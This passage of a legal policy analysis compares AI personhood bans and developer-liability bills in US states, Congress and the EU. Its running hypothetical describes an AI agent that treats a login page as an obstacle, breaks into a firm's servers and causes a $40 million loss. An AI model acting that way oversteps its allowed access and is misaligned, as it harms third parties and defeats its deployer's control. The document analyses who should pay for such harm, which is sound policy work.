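TechNet, a trade group whose members include several leading AI firms, opposes Ohio's House Bill 469, according to Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings, the last in November 2025. The bill will lapse if the legislature does not pass it by the end of 2026.

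### Whether a ban reaches a company managed by software

A company is a legal person whether a human or a program makes its decisions. AI Frontiers notes that the enacted bans do not address whether software can run a company, and suggests using that gap to test the idea. In Idaho, despite its ban on AI personhood, a deployer could still put its agent and $2 million into an LLC, and an outsider with a larger claim could collect only $2 million from it.

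Tennessee's law might indirectly prevent AI systems from managing LLCs. Its sponsors complained about companies that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (2025), the law professor Robert Rhee explains that American corporations must have human managers, while other kinds of firm may also appoint legal persons such as companies. If a Tennessee statute requires an LLC's manager to be a "person", the law's new definition of that word should disqualify software.

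HB 469 would make the appointment of an AI manager void in any kind of company. That conflicts with the idea behind Delaware's draft law, although courts usually let the state where a company was formed decide who may manage it. A deployer can easily avoid either rule by letting the agent make the decisions without a title. It can appoint an employee who approves whatever the agent recommends, or adopt an operating agreement like the one Bayern described, which binds the company to follow a program's output.

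### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) is a model state bill that bans AI personhood and holds developers liable for their models. A frontier model would count as a product, and its developer as the manufacturer, unless the developer proves that someone else altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen and that the alteration caused the harm.

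Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct helped cause the harm would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the whole loss from any one of them, and whoever paid could then claim contributions from the others. Contracts that make customers cover the developer's liability would be void because, the institute says, developers use them to shift liability to businesses that have little ability to test or fix the model.

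The bill would also bar the defence that a model acted autonomously and, unlike California's AB 316, the defence that it acted "unexpectedly or contrary to its design".

Developers would still not have to pay for every accident, because the victim must prove a defect under the state's existing law, and the test for a defective design is often close to negligence. The bill would help victims by listing factors for courts to consider, including the developer's testing and whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time. If the developer could not produce its test results and logs, the court could assume they were unfavorable to the developer.

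Suppose the outsider's state adopts this bill. The outsider shows that the model tends to treat a login page as an obstacle to get around, and that the break-in took ten minutes. The developer replies that the deployer had a stop button. Under the bill, a control that nobody could practicably have used in time does not by itself prove that the model was safe. If the court finds the model defective, the developer owes $40 million.

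Suppose the court finds the developer and the agent's company equally responsible. The developer can claim $20 million from that company but collect only $2 million, so the developer bears $38 million. The liability shield still protects the deployer, but the developer, rather than the outsider, bears the unpaid loss. The developer could not protect itself by making the deployer guarantee the debt, because that contract would be void. It could, however, refuse to supply businesses that keep their agents in companies with almost no assets, or charge them more.

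The bill's wording could weaken this result, because it makes each company jointly and severally liable only "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate (legally sufficient) cause of the harm. A developer could argue that this phrase limits its liability to its own half. The outsider would answer that joint and several liability would then have no effect, and that the bill deals with the companies' shares separately.

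Under the bill, a developer could not avoid liability by putting the model in a subsidiary. The definition of a developer includes any company that controls one through day-to-day authority over the model's development or release, but not passive investors. The bill has no equivalent rule for deployers.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a companion bill that would impose strict liability without requiring proof of a defect. It covers only catastrophes, such as 100 deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months. Deployers would not be liable under it but could still face ordinary claims.

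A $40 million loss falls below this bill's threshold. If a flaw in the model caused the same loss at 26 firms, the total would be $1.04 billion and the developer would be liable for all of it. Illinois's SB 3444 used almost the same threshold to shield developers from liability instead.

### The AI LEAD Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a federal bill in September 2025 that would make developers liable but does not mention AI personhood. The U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would let a claimant sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. In the last case, the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". The bill defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could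 not easily argue that harm from such behavior had nothing to do with its design.

Under the bill, a deployer would be liable only if it substantially modified the system, intentionally misused it, or had to stand in for a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. If the outsider sued both companies and the developer could pay, the court would have to dismiss a deployer that had merely given its agent too much access. The outsider could still sue the deployer for negligence under state law, because the bill overrides only state laws that conflict with it.

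The bill covers financial injury, so it would help a business that an AI agent had tricked into wiring $40 million to a stranger, whereas negligence law generally would not. But the section on who can sue lists attorneys general, "an individual" and classes of individuals, so the developer would argue that a company cannot sue. That would be an odd result for a bill with a section headed "harm to business or consumer", and the sponsors could fix it by changing one word.

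In December 2026, Transformer described a discussion draft in Congress called the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The example closely fits that description, since nobody intended the break-in and the outsider had no contract with either company. If the outsider did not have to prove carelessness or a defect, the draft's rule would be much stronger than the AI LEAD Act's.

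### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the previous rules. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, so a claimant can pursue the developer of a model that another company built into its service. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract. A court can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

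The outsider would get nothing under these rules, because the directive allows only human beings to claim and excludes data used for professional purposes. If the agent had wiped a family's photographs instead of a firm's servers, the family could claim, though probably for far less than $40 million.

The European Commission had planned a second law that would have made it easier for businesses as well as individuals to prove carelessness. The Future of Life Institute (2023) called the two laws the "two prongs" of the EU's framework for AI liability. The Commission withdrew the second proposal in 2025, so the outsider would have to rely on each country's ordinary law.

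### Bans and developer liability compared

The table shows whether each measure would give the outsider a claim against the developer for the full $40 million if it could prove that the model was defective.

| Measure | Bars AI personhood? | A $40m claim against the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho and Utah statutes | Yes | No new claim |
| Ohio's HB 469 | Yes | Yes |
| Model product liability bill | Yes | Yes |
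| Model catastrophe bill | Yes | No, the loss is too small |
| AI LEAD Act | No | Yes, if a company can sue |
| EU directive | No | No, only human beings can claim |

A legislature could both make AI systems legal persons and hold their developers strictly liable. The outsider would have two parties to sue and could recover full damages from the developer. That would be far better for the outsider than Idaho's law.

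### The case against early bans

AI Frontiers accepts that today's language models probably should not be legal persons, but argues that a permanent ban is premature. It argues that personhood could fill the responsibility gap and that penalties could deter AI agents that own property. Legislatures would find it harder to test these ideas after banning AI personhood.

A ban on AI personhood alone would leave the liability gap open, while strict developer liability would fill it without personhood. AI Frontiers itself mentions strict liability as a possible solution for today's models. The argument about deterrence depends on evidence that does not yet exist. Hoel and Aguirre also warn that legal personhood could make AI systems harder to control.

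Tony Rost, who runs the organisation The Harder Problem, objects in The Regulatory Review that none of the bans has an expiry date or provides for scientific review. He suggests that Oklahoma could have made its ban lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it. Another option is a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science of AI minds had changed. Either change would do victims very little harm, especially if the rules on who pays stayed in force after the ban lapsed. Ohio's bill could also drop its declaration that AI is not sentient, which has no bearing on who should pay for harm an AI causes.

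A personhood ban can also fail to block the defences that companies use. The Institute for Family Studies notes that Character.AI's lawyers argued that the First Amendment protects speech regardless of its source. A company could also claim a chatbot's output as its own speech. Because the company is already a legal person, a law about the chatbot's status would not prevent that claim.

### Small developers and open models

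The institute's product liability bill is broader than Tsalidis's description of it, which includes only the few companies that train or control the most powerful models, and not start-ups. The bill covers anyone who trained a model with more than a set amount of computing, 10^26 operations in the draft, "or" anyone who "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model. A start-up that downloads such a model and maintains its own version could therefore count as a manufacturer. The companion bill uses "and" instead of this "or", which would exclude most start-ups. Making the same change in the product liability bill would reduce its coverage only slightly, since it separately makes anyone who substantially alters a model the manufacturer of the altered version.

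Open-weight models are harder to deal with because their developers publish the files that make up the model, and anyone can then run or change a copy. Under the product liability bill, a developer could not blame a customer's changes if it should have known that publishing the files would make those changes possible. The catastrophe bill would make the developer strictly liable for foreseeable disasters for five years after release. A developer that gave its model away might have no income from it to pay such claims, and could not repair or recall the copies. Some developers would stop publishing their models, and researchers and small businesses would lose access to them.

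Developers also have reason to take more care before releasing a model they cannot recall. The EU directive offers a reasonable compromise. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but holds a company liable if it builds that software into a commercial product. The AI LEAD Act has no such exemption, and its definition of AI covers much simpler systems than frontier models. But it would make a deployer liable in place of a foreign developer that no American court could reach. A business choosing a free model from abroad would then have to consider who would pay for the model's mistakes.

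### Mistakes by deployers, and insurance

Developers can fairly object that they do not control how customers use their models. In the example, a court might put 90 per cent of the fault on the agent's company for giving the agent far too much access. Under the institute's product liability bill, the developer would still pay $38 million, because the agent's company has only $2 million. This is harsh, but the outsider did nothing wrong, and the developer at least had a chance to choose its customers.

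*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also points out that general-purpose models can be dangerous because of what they can do, regardless of their intended use. That supports holding the developer responsible for a model that can break into servers. The argument is less persuasive when the deployer has switched off the safeguards. In that case the AI LEAD Act's approach seems better, because it protects developers from strict liability for harm caused solely by a customer's unauthorised modification.

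The complete ban on indemnities is also hard to justify. A small shop needs protection from a contract that makes it pay for the developer's mistakes, because it cannot test a frontier model or negotiate with its developer. A large bank can do both, and might accept the risk in exchange for a lower price. A legislature could void these contracts only when the customer is small.

Indemnities also help companies decide who should buy insurance. If a contract makes the deployer responsible, the deployer can insure the $40 million risk and the developer may need less cover. Without an indemnity, both might have to insure the whole amount, even though the outsider can recover it only once. The catastrophe bill avoids some of this duplication by making only developers strictly liable. This fits Zucca's argument, as reported by Legal Theory Blog, that the developer's incentives matter most when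 many agents share a defect.

Neither model bill requires developers to carry insurance, however. If Trout is right that hardly any insurer would sell much more than $500 million of catastrophe coverage, a developer could insure only about half of the smallest property loss to which the catastrophe bill applies. The largest developers could pay the rest themselves, but a smaller one might go bankrupt and be unable to pay its victims' valid claims.
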